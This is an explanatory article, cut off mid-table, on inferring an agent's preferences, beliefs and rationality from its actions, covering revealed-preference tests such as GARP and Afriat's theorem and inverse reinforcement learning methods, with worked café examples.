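# Inferring agents' preferences and rationality from their observed actions

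## What an observer is trying to infer

An observer tries to work out, from an agent's actions alone, what the agent wants, what it believes and how well it pursues its aims. The agent can be anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a robot. Economists have studied this problem since the 1930s as revealed preference, control engineers since the 1960s as inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers since 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Psychologists study how people, including infants, solve it in daily life. An agent's wants, beliefs and competence jointly produce its actions, and many different combinations of the three produce the same action.

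Suppose a woman walks past a café two steps away and goes into another café six steps away. She may like the far café enough to walk the four extra steps. She may believe the near one is closed. She may be acting from habit, having gone to the far café every morning for years without comparing the two. Or she may be lost and not have noticed the near café. All four explanations fit what she did, but they lead to different predictions about which café she will choose next time.

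| Explanation | The street stays the same | She sees an "open" sign at the near café | She reads that the far café is shut today |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the far café | Far café | Far café | Near café |
| She thinks the near café is closed | Far café | Near café | Neither |
| Habit | Far café | Far café | Walks to the far café's locked door |
| She is lost | Could end up anywhere | Probably the near café | Could end up anywhere |

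Watching her repeat the same walk a hundred times would rule out that she is lost, but not the other three explanations. The sign and the notice are more useful than the repetitions for telling these apart, because they change what she knows or what she can get. More than one explanation can also be true at once. She might like the far café slightly better and half suspect that the near one is closed.

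### Terms and notation

A walk is a sequence of choices, and the usual model of such a sequence is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work on inferring preferences in econometrics and machine learning, both of which base that work on this model. An MDP has a set of states s (where the woman is standing, which cafés are open) and a set of actions a (step forward, go in). Transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward function* r(s, a) gives a number for how much the agent wants each combination of state and action. Economists call this utility, especially where choices do not form a sequence.

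The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward the longer it is delayed. If γ is 0.9 per step and we ignore the effort of walking, a coffee worth 15 six steps away counts for about 8.0 now, while a coffee worth 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. A woman this impatient would therefore stop at the near café even though she likes the far one 50% more.

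A *policy* π(a | s) is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Even with unlimited observations of behaviour, an observer could learn only the policy. A *belief* is what the agent takes, rightly or wrongly, to be true about its situation or the effects of its actions. The *planner* is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors and biases in that process. A perfect planner and a forgetful one can produce different policies from the same reward function.

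Rawat and Rust point out an awkward feature of perfect planning in an MDP: in each state it almost always selects one best action with certainty. Real behaviour varies. The common repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that an agent picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the agent can expect afterwards. The *efficiency parameter* β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity it approaches perfect choice.

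Econometricians derive the same formula by assuming that the agent always takes the best action but that the observer cannot see everything that bears on it, such as a heavy bag or a friend waiting at the far café. The formula follows if those hidden influences have an extreme value distribution. On this reading, a low β reflects the observer's ignorance rather than the woman's carelessness, but the observer cannot tell which explanation is right from the frequencies of her choices alone.

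### Running a model of choice backwards

In nearly every method in this field, the observer assumes how an agent's preferences produce its actions, then uses that assumption to infer which preferences would have produced the actions that occurred. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, describe rationality in such models as a tool, since the observer treats the agent as a rational but noisy planner to infer its intentions.

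In the café example, suppose that each step subtracts 1 from a café's value to the woman and that there is no discounting. Under one hypothesis, she values the near café at 10 and the far one at 15, which leaves 8 and 9 after the walk. Under the other, she values both at 10, which leaves 8 and 4. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a 73% chance that she chooses the far café under the first hypothesis and about 2% under the second. An observer who began with even odds and saw her choose the far café should now be about 98% confident that she prefers it.

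With β = 0.1 the two chances are 52% and 40%, and the same walk should leave the observer only 57% confident. The walk is now much weaker evidence of the woman's preference because the observer assumes she chooses less reliably.

Methods differ in what they hold fixed. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and solved for the reward function. Inverse planning, the Bayesian approach common in cognitive science, infers goals and sometimes beliefs or β as well. An observer who holds nothing fixed cannot separate preferences from irrationality using behaviour alone, as a later section proves.

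### Four origins

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). By this definition, a shopper who picks one bundle of goods when she could have had another has revealed a preference for the one she picked, and no claim about her mind is necessary. The proposal led to the consistency tests that economists still use, though most economists did not follow Samuelson in giving up mental states.

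One reason is that choices depend on beliefs. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, uses Romeo as the counterexample. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when he could still elope with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet. The woman who thinks the near café is closed is a milder case. A defender of Samuelson can reply that "preference" is a technical term in economics and need not match ordinary speech. Hausman answers that economists do not keep to the technical meaning, since they explain share prices by what investors believe and analyse games by ranking outcomes that no player can choose.

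Psychologists approached the subject through the study of perception. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story, typically of two men fighting over a woman. The remaining student described the film in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

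Heider and Simmel ran the film backwards for another group, so that the small triangle and the disc now moved behind the large triangle. Of the nine students who named one side as the source of the movement in that scene, four saw the pair chasing the large triangle and five saw the large triangle leading the pair. Their choice matched the character they had already given the large triangle. Those who saw a chase had made it a coward or a wrongdoer, while some of those who saw it leading had made it a landlord or salesman showing off a house. Heider and Simmel concluded, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves." Viewers inferred the motive from the surrounding events. Cardboard shapes have no motives, so the experiment shows how readily people make such inferences but cannot test their accuracy.

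Engineers normally specify a cost and then compute the control law (the rule by which a machine responds to its state) that minimizes that cost. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started instead from the control law and asked for every cost under which it would be optimal. For linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs (costs that grow with the square of the error), Kalman showed that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost if and only if its feedback does not amplify the effect of variations in the system's components at any frequency.

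A year later, in a report for NASA titled *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the question to human operators. They asked what criterion a person steering a machine is optimizing, if that person is performing optimally. Their data were inconclusive, but they noted that Kalman's restrictions matter because, if the cost function can be chosen freely, any control system is optimal for some cost function, even an unstable system.

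The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the general account of what an observer is doing. He distinguishes three ways to predict a system. An observer taking the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. An observer taking the *design stance* assumes that the system will work as its maker intended, which is how people predict alarm clocks. An observer taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it has had the chance to learn, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. The intentional stance works on people, mammals and chess computers. It even works to some extent on lightning. Dennett's electrician explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes settles for second best.

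Dennett's more contested claim is that any system is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Hausman, by contrast, takes preferences to be subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. This disagreement affects what counts as a correct inference. If preferences are inner causes, one explanation can be true and another false even when both predict every choice equally well. On Dennett's view, it is much less clear what would make one of them wrong.

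Dennett said little about irrationality. The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and "revises downward as circumstances dictate", but Dennett set aside the question of how to revise. Much of the later technical work is an attempt to answer that question.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Revising downward requires knowing what one is revising, and writers on this subject use "rational" for three different things.

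Economists usually use "rationality" to mean *consistency*. In Hausman's example, a person who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. Revealed preference tests check whether any stable ranking, whatever it contains, could account for a set of choices.

Psychologists and roboticists more often mean *efficiency*, the use of good means to a goal. If the woman zigzagged to the far café every morning for no reason, she would be perfectly consistent but inefficient. Gandhi and colleagues review evidence that infants expect agents to move efficiently. Estimates of β measure efficiency, but only relative to a goal that the observer has assumed or inferred. Ng and Russell's original form of IRL does not measure efficiency, because it assumes optimal behaviour.

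In everyday speech, "rational" often means having *sensible goals*. Requiring preferences to be consistent rules out almost no goals. Hausman's Peter would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than carrots, and under the economist's model he counts as irrational only if he also prefers being healthy. Hausman also cites Derek Parfit's imaginary person who does not care about anything that will happen on a future Tuesday, which seems irrational even if it conflicts with none of the person's other preferences.

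None of the methods measures whether an agent's goals are sensible, but most rely on an assumption about which goals are. Dennett's observer assumes from the start that people want food, comfort and survival, and needs a special explanation before accepting that they want something bizarre. Bayesian methods include a similar assumption as a prior probability, which treats some goals as more likely than others before the agent has moved. An observer who thinks it absurd to walk four extra steps for coffee will favour the closed café or the habit as an explanation, and the walk itself provides no evidence to correct this.

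### Predicting an action and explaining it

An observer who only wanted to predict what the woman will do tomorrow would not need to infer any of this. *Imitation learning* fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the actions serve a purpose. Gandhi and colleagues note that machine-learning systems typically work this way, predicting clicks or likes without representing the goals behind them. Such a system would predict the woman's choices very well as long as the street stayed the same, because it would only need to learn that she goes to the far café.

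The reason to infer a reward function is that it should still apply when the environment changes. *Learning from humans*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function, more than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A planner can use a reward function to produce a policy for states the agent has not met, whereas a policy records what the agent did in the states it has met.

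Rawat and Rust give an example from tax policy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show how buyers would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the same drivers would behave at other rates. Their model predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A purely statistical summary of past purchases could not have supported that prediction or measured anyone's welfare.

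The advantage depends on the explanation being right. Suppose the woman avoids the near café because she believes it is closed, but the observer's model doesn't allow for false beliefs, so the observer infers that she strongly dislikes it. The inferred reward function will fit every walk she has taken so far, but it will wrongly predict that she keeps walking past the café after she learns it is open.

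## Testing whether choices fit any stable preference

Before inferring what an agent wants, an observer can check whether any stable preference could have produced its choices. Economists do this by searching records of prices and purchases for inconsistent choices.

Suppose the woman from the café example buys coffees and buns. She spends 5 on each of two days, and the prices change overnight.

| | Price of a coffee | Price of a bun | Cost of one coffee and two buns | Cost of two coffees and one bun |
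|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 5 (she buys this) | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 (she buys this) |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's order and had 1 left for another coffee. If she likes having more, she must rank Monday's order above Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's order and had 1 left for another bun, so she must also rank Tuesday's order above Monday's. No fixed ranking is consistent with both purchases.

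### The weak and generalized axioms

A buyer facing a list of prices p chooses a bundle of goods x, which costs p·x. She reveals a preference for x over another bundle y if y would have cost no more (p·x ≥ p·y), and a strict preference if y would have cost less (p·x > p·y).

Samuelson introduced the *weak axiom of revealed preference* in 1938. It requires that a buyer who has revealed a preference for bundle x over a different bundle y never buy y when she can afford x. The coffee and bun purchases violate this axiom.

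The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, so it misses contradictions that appear only across three or more. Suppose the woman buys one drink a day and always pays 2 for it. On Monday she buys coffee when tea costs 1 and juice costs 3. On Tuesday she buys tea when juice costs 1 and coffee costs 3. On Wednesday she buys juice when coffee costs 1 and tea costs 3. She has revealed a preference for coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee. No two of these purchases contradict each other, so the weak axiom doesn't detect the cycle.

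A buyer satisfies the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) if her purchases contain no chain, of any length, in which she reveals a preference for each bundle over the next and a strict preference for the last bundle over the first. Unlike the weak axiom, GARP allows her to choose one of two equally expensive bundles on one day and the other on a different day, because she may be indifferent between them.

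### Afriat's theorem

A buyer who maximizes a utility function that rises with the quantity of goods will obviously satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as an equivalence. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra goods add less and less.) Either condition holds exactly when one can find a number uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

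uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

Here uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought at time t, and λᵗ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer at that time. Linear programming can search for such numbers quickly.

The search fails for the coffees and buns because the inequalities require Tuesday's order to have a lower utility than Monday's, by at least Monday's λ, and also require Monday's order to have a lower utility than Tuesday's.

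Now suppose the woman had bought more of whatever was cheap: three coffees and one bun on Monday, then one coffee and three buns on Tuesday. Each order costs 5 on the day she buys it and would have cost 7 on the other day, so she has revealed no preference between them and the test finds no contradiction. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's method then builds this utility function for c coffees and b buns:

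U(c, b) = the smaller of (c + 2b − 5) and (2c + b − 5)

It assigns a utility of 0 to both orders and at most 0 to anything else she could have afforded on either day. But setting u to 1 for either Monday's order or Tuesday's would also satisfy the inequalities. The test shows that some stable preference fits her purchases, but not which of the two orders she likes better.

The test also depends on the theorem's small assumption that for every bundle there is a slightly different one that the buyer would like better. Without this assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function would fit any purchases, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles can choose any of them.

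Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson's attempt to do without utility ended in tools for constructing utility functions from choices.

### Afriat's efficiency index

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one small mistake by the buyer is enough to fail it. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how badly a set of purchases fails. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase of x counts as revealing a preference over y only if y would have cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. Lowering e discards the comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only a little cheaper. Afriat's *efficiency index* is the largest e at which no contradiction remains.

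With e = 0.9, the 5 the woman spent counts as 4.5, which is still more than the rejected order's price of 4, so the contradiction remains. With e = 0.8, it counts as 4, the same as that price. She no longer reveals a strict preference on either day, so her choices satisfy GARP. Her index is 0.8, which economists interpret as wasting up to 20% of her money through inconsistency. Unlike the efficiency parameter β, this index does not require the observer to assume or infer a particular goal. But it depends on the worst contradiction, so one bad lapse can determine the score for a long record of careful purchases.

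A high score means little if the buyer had few chances to contradict herself. If the woman had 12 to spend on Tuesday, she could afford everything she could on Monday, and no way of spending the full 12 would contradict Monday's purchase. Household records often have this weakness, because incomes rise over time while relative prices change little. Even when budgets cross, two purchases are a weak test. If the woman chose at random each day among all the ways to spend exactly 5, including on fractions of a bun, she would contradict herself only one time in nine.

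### A test on 1,182 Dutch adults

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the budgets themselves. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times. Only one account would pay out, and each had a 50% chance of being that account. In each round, the computer drew a random budget line, which set how many points in one account a person had to give up for a point in the other, and the person clicked on a spot on the line. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid €0.25 for each point won in it.

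The average efficiency index was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Within the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, people with less education 2.6 points below those with more, women 2.4 points below men, and older people 5.1 points below younger people.

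Choi and colleagues then tested whether the scores were related to household wealth. Their main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of the person who managed each household's finances. After adjusting for income, education, age and other characteristics, they found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more household wealth. Similar analyses gave figures from 15% to 19%. The association hardly changed when they also accounted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live.

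The estimate is imprecise, and a correlation cannot show that inconsistent choices make people poorer. It is still some evidence that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment. The index also does not simply duplicate the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test of cognitive ability with three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. The correlation between the two was only 0.19.

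### Consistent mistakes

Someone who put every point into the same account in all 25 rounds would get a perfect score of 1, because those choices fit a preference for points in that account alone. But both accounts were equally likely to pay, so on a line that offered at most 50 points in that account or 100 in the other, she would be choosing a 50% chance of 50 points over a 50% chance of 100. Choi and colleagues regard this as an error whatever a person's attitude to risk. Only 29 of the 1,182 people came very close to putting every point into the same account in every round, but milder versions of the error were common.

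To detect choices that put more points into the more expensive account, the researchers added to each person's choices a mirror image in which the two accounts were swapped. Because the accounts have the same odds, a person who cares only about money should be equally happy with the mirrored choices. Putting more points into the more expensive account therefore counts as an inconsistency. With the mirrored choices included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The researchers could apply this stricter test only because they knew the odds and assumed that people wanted more money. The stricter score did not help predict wealth once they controlled for the original score.

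Failing the ordinary test is ambiguous too. The person may have misclicked or miscalculated, her tastes may have changed between rounds, or she may have used a rule of thumb to save effort. Some rules of thumb produce contradictory choices (a later section covers these systematic mistakes), while others produce consistent choices that do not match what the person wants. The consistency tests that researchers now run on language models, also covered later, are ambiguous in the same way.

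### What counts as the same option

All of these tests assume that the observer knows when an agent faces the same option twice. The economist Amartya Sen attacked this assumption in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values.

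In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. She would like an apple but does not want to take the last one. Her choices look contradictory because she turns down an apple in favour of nothing, then takes the same apple when nothing is still an option. In an older example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frogs' legs, because she infers from the frogs' legs that the kitchen is ambitious enough to be trusted with a steak.

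Describing the options in more detail can make the guest's choices consistent, but it can do the same for any set of choices. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" become different options, which the guest ranks differently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, imagines someone who cares about taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the observer describes options that finely, the same option never comes up twice, so no choices can conflict. The woman with the coffees and buns would also pass the test if "a bun when buns are expensive" counted as a different good from "a bun when buns are cheap".

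Economists usually prevent this by stipulating that people care only about the goods in the bundle. Schwarz objects that real people care about other things, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent them. Sen's argument seems right, as far as it goes, that an observer needs some view of what the agent cares about before counting contradictions. The observer can assume such a view fairly safely in an experiment about points and money, but not at a dinner party.

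### Choices and beliefs

Hausman objects that a choice reveals a preference only to an observer who knows what the agent believes, as the case of Romeo illustrates. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) gives another example, from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli, Vincent because he likes it best and Tony because he wrongly thinks that Pizza Vesuvio, which he prefers, is closed.

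A consistency test cannot detect Tony's mistake. As long as he believes that Vesuvio is closed, he will go to Bella Napoli every week and never contradict himself. If he finds out that Vesuvio is open and starts going there, his choices will contradict each other, although he has only corrected an error.

Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that beliefs matter but argues that economists can keep the theory by adopting only a "limited mentalism". They should describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, including any feature the agent perceives whose presence or absence would change the choice. Under this description, Tony chooses Bella Napoli from a list that does not contain Vesuvio, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two. Preference can still mean a pattern of choice, with no claim about the mental process that produces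 it.

Hausman replies that on this account Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and nobody can see from their behaviour which choice each is making. Schwarz doubts that the rule about beliefs is precise enough. Someone who knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mixes up which is which, will reach for the petrol. Describing her options as "a cup of water or a cup of petrol" fits her beliefs about them, yet she does not prefer petrol. Beck objects to the rule about features. A feature probably changes someone's choice because she has a preference about it, so an observer who decides which features to include is already using information about her preferences.

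These objections weaken Thoma's claim that economists can do without any account of motives. For an observer, though, the two sides differ less than they seem to, because both require information about beliefs that choices alone do not provide. They disagree mainly about what "preference" should refer to.

Thoma's usage has the advantage of generality. It covers choices people make from habit, impulse or duty as well as after deliberation, and Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that researchers have applied the same theory to rats and pigeons. The theory requires only that an agent respond consistently to what it registers about its surroundings. Hausman concedes that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this broader sense, even if their choices come about quite differently from a person's.

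## Recovering a reward function from skilled behaviour

A consistency test shows only whether some stable preference could explain an agent's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the preference itself, as a reward function. The observer usually knows the rest of the Markov decision process (MDP) and assumes that the agent is optimal or nearly so.

A street of three squares in a row is enough to show how the main methods work. The woman's home is on the first square, the near café on the second and the far café on the third. At each step she moves one square forward or back, and a step that would take her off the street leaves her where she is. Her discount factor γ is 0.5, and her reward depends only on the square she is on. The observer sees that she always steps forward, whichever square she is on.

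### Which rewards make a policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterized every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. Call the observed action in each state a₁, and list the rewards of all the states in a vector R. As The Gradient sets out the result, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

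Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value V of each state to an agent who keeps following the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state be at least as high under the observed action as under any other. The proof in Oh's lecture notes, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is short because the reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so the actions can differ only in the expected value of the next state.

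On the street, always stepping forward gives these values:

- V(far) = 2R(far)
- V(near) = R(near) + R(far)
- V(home) = R(home) + ½R(near) + ½R(far)

Stepping forward is optimal if V(far) is at least V(near) and V(near) is at least V(home). These conditions simplify to R(far) ≥ R(near) and R(home) ≤ ½R(near) + ½R(far). The observer has learned that the woman likes the far café at least as much as the near one, and likes home no more than she likes the two cafés on average.

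Many different rewards satisfy both conditions. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for home, near café and far café do, and so do −1, 0 and 0, which describe a woman who has no interest in coffee but dislikes being at home. Rewards of zero everywhere satisfy the conditions in any MDP, because multiplying the matrices by a vector of zeros always gives zero. Every policy is optimal under zero rewards, since the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

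To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function that gives the observed action the largest possible advantage over the next best action, summed over all states. Doubling every reward would double this margin, so they capped the size of the rewards. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, to favour functions that reward only a few states. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. Parr (2024) lays it out in *Learning From Observing Behavior*.

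If the margin is the difference in value between the squares that the two actions lead to, the total on the street is 3R(far) − R(near) − 2R(home). Limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 gives these solutions:

| Penalty λ | R(home) | R(near) | R(far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The woman behaves identically in every row, so whether the observer concludes that she dislikes being at home depends on λ, which the observer chose. Ng and Russell rightly called these criteria heuristics, because they select a simple answer that the woman's behaviour does not establish as the true one.

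### Matching features instead of rewards

Abbeel and Ng (2004) had a more modest aim in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a machine to perform a task as well as its demonstrator, whether or not it recovered the demonstrator's reward function. Their main example was driving, which they could do competently but couldn't write down how they traded off speed, distance and lane changes.

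They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). A feature might record whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted total of each feature that an agent following it can expect:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are at most ε apart, their values differ by at most ε, provided that the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than 1. A learner can therefore do as well as the woman by matching her μ, without knowing her w.

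Suppose the features record only which square she is on. She starts at home, moves to the near café one step later, and one step after that reaches the far café, where she stays. With γ = 0.5, her feature expectations are (1, 0.5, 0.5).

The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms starts with any policy, such as staying at home, which has feature expectations of (2, 0, 0). Subtracting these from the woman's gives (−1, 0.5, 0.5), the first guess at the weights. The algorithm then computes an optimal policy for that guess. Walking to the far café and staying there is optimal, and so is shuttling between the cafés for ever.

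If the planning program returns the first policy, the features match and the algorithm stops, with weights that make the two cafés equally good and both better than home. If it returns the second, the algorithm runs another round. It mixes the policies it has so far to match the woman's features as closely as possible, and uses the remaining difference as its next guess at the weights. The new weights are proportional to (−1, −4, 5), and they make her actual walk the only optimal one. In both cases the learner ends up walking exactly as she does, but the first set of weights ranks the near café above home and the second ranks it below.

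Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not find the true reward function. They guarantee only that the learner will perform about as well as the demonstrator, who need not be optimal. They prove that the number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall in performance.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

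When an agent sometimes makes mistakes, its feature counts may match no single optimal policy, while many different mixtures of policies match them equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Of all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the agent's average feature counts, they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours particular paths no more than the counts require. If actions have certain effects, this distribution is

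P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ holds its feature counts, θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The observer chooses the weights that make the observed paths most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is the observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

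If the woman visits the far café more often than the model predicts, the observer raises the weight on the far café. At the solution, the observed and expected counts are equal.

Suppose the woman takes two steps from home on each of ten mornings and is less reliable than before. Every path has the same length, so the observer can set the reward for home to 0 and count visits to the two cafés.

| Path from home | Near café visits | Far café visits | Mornings | Probability with zero weights | Probability with fitted weights |
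|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| Home, near café | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 5% |
| Near café, home | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 5% |
| Near café, far café | 1 | 1 | 8 | 25% | 80% |

She averages 0.9 visits to the near café and 0.8 to the far café per morning. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 0.75 and 0.25, so the gradient is (0.15, 0.55) and both weights rise at first. As the far café's weight grows, the model predicts that she will pass the near café more often on the way, so the near café's weight must then fall. The exact solution is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for the near café and ln 16, or about 2.77, for the far one. The near café's weight is negative even though she reached it on nine mornings out of ten, because she passes it on the way to the far café.

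Ziebart and colleagues argued for assigning probabilities to whole paths instead of applying the Boltzmann formula to each action and valuing that action as if the agent would choose perfectly afterwards. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same road. Under the action-based model, a driver takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under the path-based model, the driver takes each route a third of the time. This is not obviously a better description of people, because a driver may well think of the two overlapping routes as one if they differ only in which side of a small park they pass.

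They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. After fitting the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best version of the action-based model. The gain over the action-based model was small, and accurate route prediction does not establish that the fitted penalties, such as 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment, are what drivers care about. Rawat and Rust describe a later and much larger application of IRL, a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

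The 2008 method handles chance events only approximately. Its successor, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, handles them properly, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL. In this version the agent follows the Boltzmann formula in every state, and the value of an action takes into account that the agent will go on choosing in the same noisy way. With β = 1,

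Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

### The same model in econometrics

Econometricians were already fitting this model under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, which John Rust applied to bus engine replacement in 1987. They attributed the variation in an agent's choices to the hidden influences described earlier rather than to noisy choosing.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models are equivalent when the hidden influences have an extreme value distribution with a mean of zero and the weight on entropy is 1. A given reward function then produces the same action values, policy and path probabilities in both models.

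According to Rawat and Rust, econometricians mainly use reward functions to predict what people would do under a new policy, such as a different tax, while machine-learning researchers mainly use them to train agents from demonstrations. Econometricians therefore have more reason to worry about reward functions that fit the same observed behaviour but predict different behaviour under new conditions.

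### What unlimited data leave open

Several things about the reward function remain undetermined even if the observer has unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses. Later sections drop the assumption that the model is correct.

If the woman is perfectly optimal, multiplying all her rewards by 100 does not change her behaviour. If she is a Boltzmann agent with a known β, an observer can infer the scale of her rewards from her behaviour, because larger rewards would make her choices more reliable. An observer who does not know β can recover only the product of β and the rewards, as the next section discusses. Adding the same constant to every reward also makes no difference unless she can end the process early, in which case a bonus for every step would give her a reason to continue for longer.

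The observer also learns little about states the agent never visits. Suppose there is a bakery one step from home in the other direction, where she could stay as long as she liked, and her rewards on the street are 0, 0 and 1. If she is optimal and never goes there, the observer can conclude that her reward for a step spent at the bakery is at most 0.5, but it could be −1,000. A Boltzmann agent would eventually visit the bakery, since she takes every action sometimes, but even her behaviour reveals nothing about places she cannot reach.

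The least obvious ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole path these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other addition to the rewards can change them without further assumptions about the MDP.

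To check the cancellation in the street example, we can use rewards of 0, 0 and 1, with a potential of 4 for the near café and 0 for the other squares. The values in the last two columns assume optimal choices after the first move.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value Q | Shaped value Q |
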